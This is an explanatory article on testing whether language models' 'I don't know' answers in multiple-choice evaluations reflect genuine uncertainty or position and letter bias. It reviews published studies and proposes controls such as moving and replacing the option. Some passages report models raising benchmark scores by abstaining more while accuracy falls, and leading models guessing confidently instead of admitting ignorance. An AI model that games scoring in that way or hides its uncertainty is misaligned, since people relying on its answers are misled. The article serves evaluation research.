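# Testing whether "I don't know" answers in multiple-choice evaluations of language models reflect real uncertainty

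## What an "I don't know" option is meant to measure

Multiple-choice tests are a common way to measure what a language model knows. The evaluator gives the model a question with a short list of answers and counts how often it picks the right one. An ordinary test of this kind forces a choice, so a model with no idea of the answer has to guess, and with four answers on offer a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. Some evaluators therefore add one more choice, "I don't know", and read its selection as a sign that the model recognises the limits of its knowledge. A question in such a test might look like this:

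Which river flows through Tbilisi, the capital of Georgia?

- A. Rioni
- B. Kura
- C. Aras
- D. Terek
- E. I don't know

The correct answer is B. Suppose two models both choose E, "I don't know". The first saw almost nothing about Georgian geography in training, and without option E it would spread its choices about evenly over the four rivers. The second learned that the Kura runs through Tbilisi, and it picks B every time when only the four rivers are listed. But it tends to choose the last option in a list of five, and it would have chosen E here even if E had been an irrelevant answer.

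The two models look the same on the answer sheet. The second model's choice is a *fake IDK answer*, meaning that something other than uncertainty caused it to select the "I don't know" option. Here the cause is position bias, a tendency to choose a particular *slot* (a place in the list, such as first or last) regardless of which option is there.

The *IDK option* is any answer choice that reads "I don't know" or an equivalent, added to a question's ordinary choices. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models independently, rotates ten phrasings of the option through two of its multiple-choice tests. Evaluators hope to use the option to detect *self-knowledge*, which here means a model's ability to tell the questions it can answer from those it cannot, and to act on the difference.

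### From a question to a score

The evaluator writes a prompt that contains the question, the lettered choices and usually a last line such as "Answer:". Sometimes a few solved examples come first. The evaluator can find out what the model chose in two ways.

One way to measure a model's uncertainty is to read the probabilities it assigns to the answers. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The evaluator compares the probabilities of the tokens A to E at the point where the answer should begin, and records the largest. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used lettered choices in this way and found that the largest models tested were well calibrated, meaning that, for example, roughly 70% of the answers to which a model gave a probability of 70% were right.

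The other way is to let the model write a reply, perhaps after reasoning at length, and have a program search the reply for an answer letter. This is called parsing.

The choice of method affects what counts as "I don't know". Suppose the probabilities for the Tbilisi question are 10% for A, 33% for B, 12% for C, 10% for D and 35% for E. The largest-probability rule records E, although the correct river, B, is only two points behind and the four rivers together have 65%. An evaluator who parses a written reply sees only the E and can't tell how close the decision was without asking the same question many times. Written replies do let the model work through the question before answering, but some are hard to classify. A reply like "probably the Kura, but I can't be sure" contains no letter, so the evaluator must decide whether to count it as B, E or an error. Wen, Yao and colleagues call this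 sort of reply partial abstention in *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of research on when models decline to answer.

Under plain accuracy scoring, a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, so "I don't know" can never beat a guess. If a wrong answer instead loses a point and "I don't know" scores zero, a guess with probability *p* of being right is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, which is positive only when *p* is above one half. A model that maximised its score would abstain whenever *p* was below one half.

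Some tests, such as Artificial Analysis's Decision Index, score the probabilities directly. The index is a set of tests built mainly for "decision models", which pick from a fixed list and return a probability for every option. Each question scores 50 × (1 + *c* − (*p* − *c*)²), where *p* is the probability on the chosen answer and *c* is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At *p* = 0.9, a right answer earns 99.5 points and a wrong one earns 9.5. Probability placed on "I don't know" lowers *p*, and as *p* approaches zero, the score approaches 50 whether or not the answer is right. Abstaining therefore earns a safe middle score, and a weak model can raise its overall score by abstaining more often.

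### The abstention rate and the abstention gap

Wen and colleagues define abstention as refusing to answer a query. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether models decline questions that have no definite answer, also counts replies that express uncertainty or point out what makes a question unanswerable. In a multiple-choice test with an IDK option, a model abstains only when it selects that option. The *abstention rate* is the share of questions on which it does so.

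A high abstention rate can be mistaken for modesty. In December 2026, the company Subquadratic released SubQ Snap 1.3, a decision model that scored higher than its predecessor on a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many academic subjects. *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) attributes the gain to abstention. The new version attempted 22% of the questions, down from 50%, and accuracy over all questions fell from 9% to 2%.

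Dividing one figure by the other shows that the old version got about 18% of the questions it attempted right, and the new version about 9%. That share would have risen if the model had simply learned to skip the questions it was going to get wrong, but it halved. Either the new version knows less about these questions or it is skipping ones it would have got right, and an evaluator can't tell which from the abstention rate.

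To find out where the abstentions fall, the evaluator needs a second run. In a *forced-choice run* the model gets the same questions without the IDK option, which shows which ones it answers correctly when it has to choose. The *abstention gap* is the abstention rate on the questions it gets wrong in the forced-choice run, minus the rate on those it gets right. Take 200 questions and two invented models, each of which gets 120 right and 80 wrong when forced to choose:

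| Model | Abstains on the 120 it gets right | Abstains on the 80 it gets wrong | Abstention rate | Abstention gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 12 (10%) | 48 (60%) | 30% | 50 points |
| Favours the last slot | 36 (30%) | 24 (30%) | 30% | 0 points |

Both models abstain 60 times. In general, if a model gets a share *r* of the questions right in the forced-choice run, and abstains at rate *x* on those questions and rate *y* on the others, its overall abstention rate is *rx* + (1 − *r*)*y* and the gap is *y* − *x*. With *r* = 0.6 and an overall abstention rate of 30%, the gap can range from −50 points, when every abstention falls on a question the model got right in the forced-choice run, to +75 points, when every abstention falls on a question it got wrong. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question has a gap of zero, so it shows no self-knowledge by this measure.

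Lucky guesses narrow the gap somewhat. Suppose a model knows 100 of the 200 answers and guesses blindly among four choices on the rest. On average, it gets 125 right in the forced-choice run, 25 by luck. If it then abstains on exactly the 100 questions it does not know, which is perfect self-knowledge, its abstention rate is 100% on the questions it got wrong and 20% on those it got right, for a gap of 80 points instead of 100. Repeating the forced-choice run helps, because a blind guess is unlikely to be right every time. Kadavath and colleagues did something similar with open questions, drawing 30 answers to each one and using the share of correct answers to measure whether the model knew it.

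### "I don't know", "cannot be determined" and "none of the above"

These three options make different claims, though evaluators sometimes treat them as the same choice. On the Tbilisi question, "None of the above" is false because the Kura is on the list. "This cannot be determined from the information given" is also false, because the question needs no further information. "I don't know" may be true of one model and false of another, so evaluators can't use an answer key to mark it right or wrong.

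"Cannot be determined" and "none of the above" are sometimes the correct answer. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a pet owner who has a prescription for a drug in milligrams per kilogram of body weight and asks how much to give the dog, without stating what the dog weighs. "Cannot be determined" is the correct answer for everybody, including a model that knows a great deal about veterinary medicine. Similarly, if "Danube" replaces "Kura" among the options in the river question, "none of the above" becomes correct, and to choose it with good reason a model must either know the right river or be able to rule out all four.

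Wen and colleagues' definitions separate the first two statements. They treat whether a query can be answered as a function of the query alone. They treat the model's confidence, the only one of the two that concerns self-knowledge, as a function of the query and the model's own response.

A model's behaviour on one of these options is a poor guide to its behaviour on another. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last choice in a large set of exam questions with "none of the above", accuracy dropped sharply. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose the new option too rarely, even after 20 solved examples, yet it was well calibrated when choosing among concrete answers. AbstentionBench tested 20 models that newer ones have since overtaken, and found that most coped with questions that have no agreed answer but struggled with questions that left out a necessary detail or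 rested on a false premise. It therefore mostly measures how well models detect defects in questions, and a model could score well without being able to predict which ordinary trivia questions it will get wrong.

The three statements also call for different responses from people who rely on the model. "I don't know" is a reason to look the answer up or ask a stronger model. If the question lacks a detail, such as the dog's weight, somebody has to supply it, and a stronger model will not help. "None of the above" means that the answer options need to be corrected. Pooling the three under a single "abstained" label loses this information, and may also count noticing a badly written question as self-knowledge.

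### Why it matters whether the answer is genuine

Developers and researchers treat abstention as a part of honesty. Kadavath and colleagues open their paper with the aim of training honest AI systems, which they say requires a system to recognise what it does and does not know. Some methods train models to produce the words "I don't know". For example, the survey by Wen and colleagues describes a 2023 data set for "honesty alignment" whose makers replaced a model's wrong or uncertain responses with that phrase and then trained on the result.

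Abstention also affects who or what handles a question. As Artificial Analysis describes the use of decision models, a business typically acts on an answer when the model's confidence clears a threshold, and otherwise passes the question to a person or a more capable model. IDK answers that don't reflect real uncertainty pass on questions the model could have handled. A worse problem is that a model that chooses IDK because of its position in the list may stop abstaining when a developer reorders the options. It will then give confident wrong answers to questions it cannot answer.

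Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. The best-known recent figures come from a test of factual knowledge that *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' page for the current version, defines the test's "hallucination rate" as the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which includes incorrect answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. A model that always guesses and never hedges scores 100%, and one that declines whenever it would have been wrong scores 0%.

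Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate in October 2026 at 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% and its Gemini 4 Argon 4%. In November, two newer OpenAI models had higher rates at maximum effort, with 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Older figures are not directly comparable because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the question set in October. On the earlier set, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

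A low rate does not mean that a model has more knowledge. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, which together with its rate of 11% means about 5 wrong answers per hundred questions. The published scores for Claude Opus 5.5 imply roughly 65 right and 17 wrong per hundred, so it answered more questions correctly but was also far more likely to guess on the rest. Very small models can also have low rates. LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, among the lowest of all, and on the earlier question set Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B as the lowest, at 1%. These models' abstentions may reflect real uncertainty or just a habit of declining. The rate cannot distinguish the two because, unlike an abstention gap, it treats every declined question alike, whether or not the model would have answered it correctly if pressed.

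*Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' account of its methods, lists the current version of AA-Omniscience as 3,000 open-answer questions. A model that declines to answer must therefore do so in its own words, and the position or letter of an option can't have influenced it. Artificial Analysis has also adapted the test into a multiple-choice version, AA-Omniscience-Decision, which includes an "I don't know" option. In that version, the option's position in the list can affect how often a model picks it.

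## How position and letters can produce an "I don't know" answer

Besides position bias, two other things could lead a model to choose option E on the Tbilisi question regardless of the words "I don't know". The model may put a higher probability on the letter E than on the other letters, whatever text is beside it. This *label bias* would follow the letter if the evaluator printed E beside the first choice instead. Or the model may copy a pattern from the solved examples at the top of the prompt. If most of those examples end in E, then E is a likely continuation after the next question.

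Many evaluators put the "I don't know" option last and give it the same letter, such as E, in every question. A preference for the last slot and a preference for the letter E then produce the same answers, and either can look like uncertainty. Solved examples in the prompt can also raise or lower the abstention rate. If they come from ordinary questions with known answers, E is always an option but never the answer, and a model that copies this pattern will avoid E even when it can't identify the right answer. If an evaluator adds an example answered "I don't know" to show that the option is available, the model may choose E even when it could have answered correctly.

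In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) studied how models pick an answer internally. They added "E. None of the above" and "F. I don't know" to every question, and neither was ever correct. They kept these two options in place when they shuffled the other answers to test how stable the model's choices were. This didn't interfere with their goal of finding the parts of the network that select an answer. But when a model chooses F under this layout, the cause could be the option's position, its letter or its text.

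Khatun and Brown (2024), in *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, found two models whose refusals were almost certainly fake. They showed 26 small open models a series of statements, from plain facts to conspiracy theories, and asked whether each was true. The choices were "Yes", "No", "Unsure / Depends" and "Prefer not to answer", initially lettered A to D in that order. They took the letter with the highest probability as each model's answer. Seventeen models chose A for all or most statements, and two mostly chose D, "Prefer not to answer". When they shuffled the four choices, those two models' answers scattered across the four texts, so the models had been picking either the letter D or the last position. The experiment can't show which, because the letters stayed in alphabetical order.

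The same experiment shows a weakness in reading a model's answer from letter probabilities. For 17 of the 26 models, the four letters together had a probability of about zero, so the evaluator was choosing among four replies that the model would hardly ever have written.

### Separating the letter from the slot

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested whether an option's position or its letter mattered more, using 20 models that are now long out of date. They first moved every correct answer to the same slot. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions in 57 subjects, LLaMA-30B got 53.1% right with the answers in their original places, 68.2% with all of them at A and 41.2% with all of them at D. Since A is both a letter and the first slot, this result alone doesn't separate the effect of the letter from that of the position.

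Zheng and colleagues therefore ran two further tests. They grouped questions by the letter of the correct answer, calculated the accuracy for each group, and used the standard deviation of these accuracies to measure bias. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points. In one test, they shuffled the letters, so the options might be labelled B, D, A, C in order. This would have averaged out a pure preference for position, but the standard deviation was still 5.1 points. In the other test, they removed the letters and asked for the text of the chosen option, and the standard deviation fell to 1.0. They concluded that the letters were the main cause of the bias.

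Removing the letters did not eliminate slot preferences, however. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B still showed a pronounced bias, and in two sizes of Llama 2 the bias rose slightly on two of the three data sets. Zheng and colleagues describe the remaining position bias as irregular, since it depended on both the model and the task. Removing the letters also changed how the researchers read the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out a whole option, and for the open models they compared the probabilities of the option texts. This change may account for some of the fall in bias.

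Solved examples in the prompt could also change a model's bias towards particular options. LLaMA-30B tended to choose C too rarely without examples, but too often with five. An evaluator who measures a model's bias without examples and then adds examples to the real test may therefore correct for the wrong bias.

### Measuring a preference when there is nothing to know

*SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) isolates a model's slot preference by removing the question. It uses thousands of "null prompts", which tell the model to pick one of several options made of random letters. Because nothing in the text favours any option, the share of choices that falls on each slot estimates the model's preference for that slot.

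Jeong and colleagues use these shares to decide where to put the correct answers in a real test. If the model picks slot *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, they place the correct answer there with probability proportional to 1/*p*ᵢ. A model that chose by slot alone would then be right with probability *n* / Σ(1/*p*ᵢ), where *n* is the number of options, and this is never more than 1/*n*. For example, if a model picks the last of five slots 40% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time, the correct answer would be in the last slot on about 9% of questions. Choosing by slot would then succeed 17% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

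The 40% suggests that this model, with nothing else to go on, would choose the final option on about 40% of questions whatever that option said, even if it said "I don't know". The estimate depends on the preference carrying over from random letters to real questions. Zheng and colleagues provide some support for this, having found that a model's preferences were moderately similar from one subject to another. The null prompt should not contain an IDK option, because "I don't know" is a sensible reply to a meaningless choice.

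Slot preferences can substantially affect a model's accuracy. When Jeong and colleagues put the correct answers only in slots that Claude 3 Haiku tended to avoid, its accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.0% to 53.3%. Either hiding the letters or shuffling the options lowered the same model's accuracy by at most three points, but doing both lowered it from 67.6% to 23.8%. The researchers take this as evidence that the model had relied on those cues, but a fault in matching replies to options seems at least as likely an explanation. The 23.8% score is slightly worse than blind guessing, and the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 398 of 500 commonsense questions correctly on all five attempts under the researchers' own method, which also hides the letters and moves the answers.

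Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, built NonsenseQA, a test of 1,000 questions, each made of five to twenty random words and followed by four options that are also random words. They marked one option as correct at random, so knowledge should not raise a model's score above 25%. They gave 13 open models five solved examples before each question, and in most runs moved the correct answer to the same slot in the examples and in the question. Several models scored above 95%, and none averaged less than 40%.

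Copying from earlier examples explains most of this. According to the conference summary of *ABCD*, a model that has just seen five examples with the answer A leans towards A again. Some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS, referred to the earlier answers in their written reasoning. Qwen3-8B did not, yet it consistently scored above 50%. An evaluator who read only its reasoning would have missed the copying.

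Nowak and colleagues then replaced the letters with identical dashes and asked for the full text of the answer. Median scores fell by 12.5 to 52 percentage points, depending on the model. Several models dropped to about 25%, but others stayed at around 50%. Removing the letters therefore weakened the copying but did not always end it, perhaps because the correct answers were still in the same position.

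The 95% figure shows how strongly a pattern in the solved examples can steer a model that has no other information, which is also when an evaluator hopes to see "I don't know". It doesn't measure these models' bias on an ordinary test, where the solved examples usually have a mixture of answers and so offer less of a pattern to copy. As a precaution, Khatun and Brown used eight solved examples with the models that needed them, and made sure that each of the four letters was the answer at least once.

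### Comparing the chosen letters with the correct ones

An evaluator can also look for bias in the results of a real test. Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, propose a measure that they call Choice Kullback-Leibler Divergence, or CKLD:

CKLD = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of questions whose correct answer has letter *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the share on which the model chose that letter. CKLD is zero when the two sets of shares match, and it grows as they diverge. It is based on the idea that a model with a favourite letter will choose that letter when it is unsure, which makes the two sets of shares differ.

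Zheng and colleagues report that on 1,000 questions with 250 correct answers at each letter, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time, B 27.3%, C 22.3% and D 15.8%. Those shares give a CKLD of 0.040, using natural logarithms. GPT-3.5 Turbo's choices were more even, giving a CKLD of 0.017. Choi and colleagues report a far higher value, 0.494, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

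Adding an IDK option can raise CKLD even when a model has no letter preference. IDK is never the correct answer, so its *p* is zero and it adds nothing to the sum, but every abstention still lowers the share of choices going to the other letters. Suppose a model with no letter preference abstains on 30% of questions, spread evenly over the answer key. For the other letters, each *q*ᵢ is then 0.7 × *p*ᵢ, and CKLD equals −log 0.7, or about 0.36, which makes the model look nine times as biased as LLaMA-30B. The evaluator can avoid this problem by computing CKLD on the forced-choice run, which shows whether the model favours one of the ordinary letters. That run can't reveal a preference for E, because it doesn't include that option.

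A low CKLD doesn't prove that a model used the content of the options, because a model that guessed evenly among the letters would also have a CKLD close to zero on a balanced test.

### Why fake IDK answers can gather on hard questions

A slot preference would show up as an abstention gap of zero if it caused the same number of abstentions on easy and hard questions, as it did for the hypothetical model in the previous section that favoured the last slot. But slot preferences may be stronger on questions a model finds hard, in which case the gap may not reveal them.

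Choi and colleagues found that on ARC-Challenge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct favoured the letter D and Bloomz-7b1 favoured A, and that each imbalance was larger among the questions the model got wrong. A natural explanation is that the letter preference has less effect when the model knows the answer. Zheng and colleagues describe the probability of each option as the product of a prior weight on its letter and a belief about its content, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 100%. A moderate prior can't overturn a belief that strongly favours one option, but it determines the choice when the belief is spread evenly.

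The Tbilisi question can show how this affects abstention. Suppose a preference for the last slot triples the weight of option E. In the table below, the first column is for a model that knows the answer, and the second is for a model that doesn't. All the numbers are invented.

| | Knows that the Kura is right | Does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Belief from content: Kura | 90% | 22% |
| Belief from content: each other river | 2.5% | 22% |
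| Belief from content: "I don't know" | 2.5% | 12% |
| Final probability: Kura | 86% | 18% |
| Final probability: each other river | 2% | 18% |
| Final probability: "I don't know" | 7% | 29% |

If the evaluator records the option with the highest probability, the answer is the Kura in the first column and "I don't know" in the second. A model that followed this pattern on every question would abstain on exactly the questions it couldn't answer. Its abstention gap would be close to the largest possible, even though the IDK option's content made it the least attractive of the five in the second column.

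The model in this example really is uncertain, which is why it rates the four rivers equally. But it answers "I don't know" because that option comes last. If the evaluator swapped the last two options, the probability of the Terek, now in last place, would rise to 46% and the probability of "I don't know" would fall to 8%. The model would then give a wrong answer instead of abstaining, although its knowledge would be the same.

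The finding by Choi and colleagues could also arise without any effect of difficulty. A preference for D causes errors when the correct answer is A, B or C, so D will be over-represented among the errors even if the preference is equally strong on every question. Their comparison can't show how much of the pattern comes from this effect and how much from uncertainty.

The sorting effect can also create an abstention gap when a model isn't uncertain about any answer. Suppose a model knows the answers to all 200 questions in a test, but on 40 of them, perhaps because of how they are worded, it picks the last option. In the forced-choice run, it chooses D on those 40 and is correct on 10, so it gets 30 questions wrong and 170 right overall. When the evaluator adds the IDK option in the last slot, the model chooses E on the same 40 questions. It now abstains on all 30 questions it got wrong and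 on 10 of the 170 it got right (6%), a gap of 94 points.

A large abstention gap is weaker evidence of self-knowledge when the IDK option never moves. If that option is always last, the evaluator can't tell whether the gap comes from the model responding to the words "I don't know" or from a preference for the last position or its letter that decides the answer when the other options are evenly matched.

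### What happened when researchers moved the option

One way to test for position effects is to put an abstaining option in different slots and see how often the model chooses it. Choi and colleagues moved an IDK option from last place to first, but their method ignores any choice of that option and takes the most probable ordinary answer, so their results show how the move affected accuracy, not how often the models chose IDK. On a set of commonsense questions, accuracy fell from 64.9% to 48.5% for Bloomz-7b1 but rose slightly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 68.1% to 69.5%. The move also shifted every ordinary answer down by one slot and one letter, which may explain the large drop for Bloomz-7b1, a model that favours A.

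Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, tested a "None of the above" option rather than "I don't know". They removed the correct answer from questions about videos and added "None of the above" as the new correct choice. With one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, they placed this option in each of the four slots in turn and shuffled the rest. The model chose it on 18.2% of questions when it was first, 27.6% when second, 29.6% when third and 24.0% when last.

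Wang and colleagues examined whether the option's position could explain why models so rarely notice a missing answer. They reasonably conclude that it can't, since the rate was low in every position. The differences between positions matter more when interpreting a single rate. The option's wording was the same and it was correct every time, yet the model chose it 1.6 times as often in the best position as in the worst. The last position ranked third of the four, so the model wasn't simply favoring the end of the list. Comparing only the first and last positions would have shown a difference of about 6 points, while the full range was more than 11.

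Content also affected the models' choices. All nine models that Wang and colleagues analysed were more likely to choose "None of the above" on questions they had answered correctly in the original test, with odds 2.7 to 5.5 times as high. That is what one would expect if knowing the right answer helps a model notice that it is missing. The increase was largest for Qwen3-VL-8B, so the model whose choices shifted with the slot also depended most on what it knew. A slot effect therefore doesn't show that every selection is fake, but it does mean that the selection rate reflects both the slot and the model's knowledge.

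The largest experiment that moved an actual "I don't know" option is in *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight open models on 9,161 images of crops, weeds, pests and plant diseases. Each classification question listed up to four possible names, followed by "None of the above" and "I don't know". The options had no letters and models replied with the name itself, which rules out label bias, but an option's position could still affect the answers.

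Models seldom chose the IDK option. Gemma-4-31B chose it most often, on 8.4% of questions when the wrong names came from the same data set as the right one. The rate fell to 2.2% when the wrong names came from other data sets and were easier to rule out. The IDK option was last in both cases, so a constant bias towards the last option can't explain the difference. Real uncertainty can explain it, but so can a bias that only takes effect when the other options look equally good, as in the Tbilisi table.

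Ranario and colleagues then put the options, including "None of the above" and "I don't know", in five random orders. In the classification questions, six of the seven models in this experiment chose each slot about as often as the correct answer appeared there, with differences of at most 1.9 percentage points. The exception, Ministral-3-14B, avoided the first slot. When the wrong names came from the same data set, it chose the first option 12.7% of the time, although the correct answer was there 17.5% of the time. None of the seven had a marked preference for the last slot. These figures pool all the options, so they can't rule out that a model treats "I don't know" differently when it comes last. But they do suggest that recent models favor particular slots much less than the ones Khatun and Brown tested.

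Small average effects can hide many changes in individual answers, however. With wrong names from the same data set, each model gave the same answer in all five orders on only 27% to 57% of questions. Some of this inconsistency is ordinary randomness, since models gave the same answer all three times on only 56% to 78% of questions when the order was fixed. Accuracy also fell by 1.1 to 3.2 points for five of the seven models when the two special options were moved from the end of the list. All the options moved at once, so the drop can't be attributed to the IDK option alone.

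Finally, Ranario and colleagues removed the IDK option. The three models that had used it most gained between 1.5 and 2.4 points of accuracy on the questions with similar names. If the whole gain came from former IDK answers, about 29% of those answers became correct for Gemma-4-31B, compared with its overall accuracy of 48%. For Muse-Glimmer-30B, the figures are about 24% and 50%. This rough estimate suggests that the models had mostly abstained on questions they found harder than average.

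Self-knowledge would produce this pattern, but so could the order of the options. Most of the former IDK answers became "None of the above", which had been second to last and was now last. A model that tends to pick the last option when unsure would make the same switch. Position preferences were weak in the shuffled runs, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Removing the option also affected models that rarely chose it. MiniCPM-V-4.7 had selected "I don't know" on fewer than 1% of questions, yet its accuracy fell by 1.4 points with similar names and by 2.7 points with names from other data sets. Evidently, the option's presence had affected how the model chose among the others. This complicates the abstention gap, which relies on a forced-choice run to show what the model would have answered. Some answers may change from right to wrong, or the reverse, because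 the list is one option shorter.

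## How replacing the text and moving the option separate the causes

Deleting the IDK option shortens the list, and that alone can change how a model chooses among the ordinary answers. Replacing the option's text keeps the list the same length. On the Tbilisi question, option E could read "I like tea" instead of "I don't know". "I like tea" is an *irrelevant-text option*, which takes the IDK option's place but has nothing to do with the question or with uncertainty. If the model picks it as often as it picked "I don't know", something other than those words is leading it to choose option E.

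The other control is to move the option to different positions. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, used both controls, but in separate experiments. They gave three models true/false questions with "Unknown" as a third choice. In one experiment, they replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" and kept it in last place. In another, they moved "Unknown" to first and second place. The two experiments don't show how often the models would have picked "Triangular" if it had been listed first.

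### The crossed design

The evaluator crosses the two controls by testing each text in each position. The example below does not come from a published protocol and assumes that each question has four ordinary answers.

1. A forced-choice run sorts the questions into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong.
2. In five more runs, "I don't know" joins the list, once in each slot.
3. In a final five runs, the irrelevant text takes its place, again once in each slot.

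This design takes 11 runs, or 2,200 prompts for 200 questions. The ten runs that include the extra option should differ only in that option's text and position. In a related test, Ling and colleagues changed only the option labels and kept the task instructions and the question "byte-for-byte identical".

The instructions have to make sense both with "I don't know" and with the irrelevant text that replaces it. "Choose one option" works in every run, but "Choose 'I don't know' if you are unsure" would refer to a missing option when the irrelevant text is in place. It is simplest to leave out solved examples, because they would have to show the extra option without teaching the model to pick it or avoid it.

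The letters stay in alphabetical order, so moving an option from last to first also changes its letter from E to A. The design therefore doesn't separate the effect of position from the effect of the letter. An evaluator could separate them by repeating the runs with different labels or no labels.

When the extra option moves, some of the ordinary answers must move too. The evaluator can keep them in the same relative order, so that each shifts by at most one place, or rotate the whole list, so that every option occupies every slot once. Han (2026) rotated the list in a test of social bias in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*. The correct answer to the questions was "unknown" because the text didn't contain enough information. A safety-trained version of Qwen3.8-27B chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when it came first, 95.4% when it came second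 and 95.2% when it came third.

Those averages are close, but 7.8% of the questions switched between abstaining and answering only because the options had moved. Small shifts can also decide whether a model passes a test. Han set a pass mark of 93% abstention in advance, and the same model failed on eight of ten shuffles of a larger question set.

Han kept only the 1,402 of 1,506 questions that had a readable reply in every rotation. If a model tends to give garbled replies when the IDK option is first, dropping only those replies leaves runs that cover different questions, and the difference between their results can look like a slot effect. Parsing faults can also produce an apparent slot effect. Han's program at first counted garbled replies such as "AB" as choices of the first slot.

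### What each control misses on its own

The table below shows four invented models on questions they can't answer. The percentages are how often each model picks the extra option.

| Model | IDK text, slots 1–4 | IDK text, slot 5 | Irrelevant text, slots 1–4 | Irrelevant text, slot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the last slot | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Takes whichever option is the odd one out | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
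| Lets the slot break near-ties | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Abstains when unsure | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The model that uses the slot to break near-ties is the one from the earlier Tbilisi table, which tripled the weight of the last option. That put "I don't know" ahead of the rivers, but it would not do the same for "I like tea". If "I like tea" started with a probability of 2%, tripling its weight would raise it to only about 6%, against 24% for each river.

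If the evaluator moves "I don't know" but never replaces its text, a model that always picks the last slot gives the same results as one that favors that slot only when options are nearly tied. Likewise, a model that picks whichever option is unlike the others gives the same results as one that abstains when unsure. A steady abstention rate across all five slots rules out position bias, but the evaluator may still conclude that a model recognizes its own uncertainty when it would have chosen an irrelevant option such as "I like tea" just as readily.

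Suppose the evaluator replaces "I don't know" with "I like tea" but leaves the option last. The model that breaks near-ties by position and the one that abstains when unsure both always choose "I don't know" and never choose "I like tea", so both seem to respond to the words. But the near-tie model will stop abstaining once a developer puts another option last.

Shuffling the list at random is a weaker test than moving the option, because it usually gives the evaluator only one average over all the slots. In the table, that average would be 20% for the near-tie model and 100% for the model that abstains when unsure. The evaluator would see that the near-tie model rarely abstains, but not that it abstains only when the option is last.

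### The sum-to-one test

A simple calculation can show whether slot preference alone could explain a set of results. Take one question and a list with *k* slots, and suppose the model ignores what the options say. It then picks slot *j* with some probability *q*ⱼ, and since it has to pick one of the slots,

*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₖ = 1.

When the IDK option is in slot *j*, the model picks it with probability *q*ⱼ. If *k* runs put the option in each slot once, its selection rates therefore add up to one and average 1/*k*. With five slots, the average is 20% whether the model picks the slots evenly or picks them 10%, 10%, 15%, 15% and 50% of the time.

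The rule holds for each question, even if the slot preference differs between questions. Slot preferences may be stronger on hard questions, so an evaluator can apply the test to only the questions the model got wrong in the forced-choice run. If the model picks "I don't know" on 37.5% of them, averaged over five slots, the five rates sum to 1.875. Slot preference can account for at most 1 of that, so some of the picks must be due to the option itself.

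Ovcharov (2026) derived this identity for correct answers in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, which tested whether models could pick out the right answers in a Ukrainian exam for judges without seeing the questions. Models saw only the four options for each of 400 questions, with the correct one placed in each slot in turn. If a model ignored the options' content, its accuracies in the four slots would sum to one.

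Amazon's Nova Pro had a sum of 1.085 and an average accuracy of 27.1%. The interval for that accuracy, 23.9% to 30.4%, includes the 25% expected from chance. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 was strongly biased toward the last slot, and its accuracy ranged from 12.2% with the correct answer first to 65.0% with it last. Its sum was 1.427, so it was also identifying some correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was right about half the time wherever the correct answer was placed, for a sum of 2.009.

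Ovcharov also changed the option labels. Sonnet 4.6 picked the first slot about 9% of the time whether the labels were Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or digits. Its bias against that slot therefore had little to do with the letter A, unlike the biases that Zheng and colleagues found in older models.

For Han's experiment, the same sum of the three abstention rates is 2.83, nearly three times what slot preference alone could produce. Unreadable replies lower the sum because they choose no slot. If 5% of replies are unreadable, a model with a pure slot preference has a sum of 0.95 instead of 1.

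A sum well above or below one means that content plays some part, but a sum of one doesn't rule this out. For example, a model might be unable to answer 20% of the questions in a test and choose "I don't know" on exactly those, wherever the option is. Its rate would be 20% in all five slots, so the sum would be one even though the model correctly identifies every question it can't answer.

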